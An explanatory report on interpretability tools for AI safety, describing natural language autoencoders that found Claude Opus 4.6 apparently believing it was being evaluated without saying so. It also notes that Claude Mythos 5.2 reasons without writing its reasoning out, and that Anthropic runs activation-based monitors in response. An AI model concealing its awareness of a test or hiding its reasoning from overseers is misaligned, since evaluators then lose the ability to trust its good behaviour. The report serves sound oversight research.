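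Evidence from inside a network can help show whether a model recognised that it was taking a test, which behaviour alone often can't settle. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used these autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An evaluator who knows this has a reason to put less weight on good behaviour in those cases, even without knowing how the model produced it.

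The descriptions may be wrong, because training doesn't directly reward them for being true. It could, in principle, lead the two language models to use a misleading phrase that still identifies the right numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed as expected.

Large interpretability teams have moved towards practical tools of this sort. Google DeepMind's team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has now made a similar shift, from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

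A model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how it reached an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. One such method, translating internal activity into text, has proved easier than explaining whole mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it.
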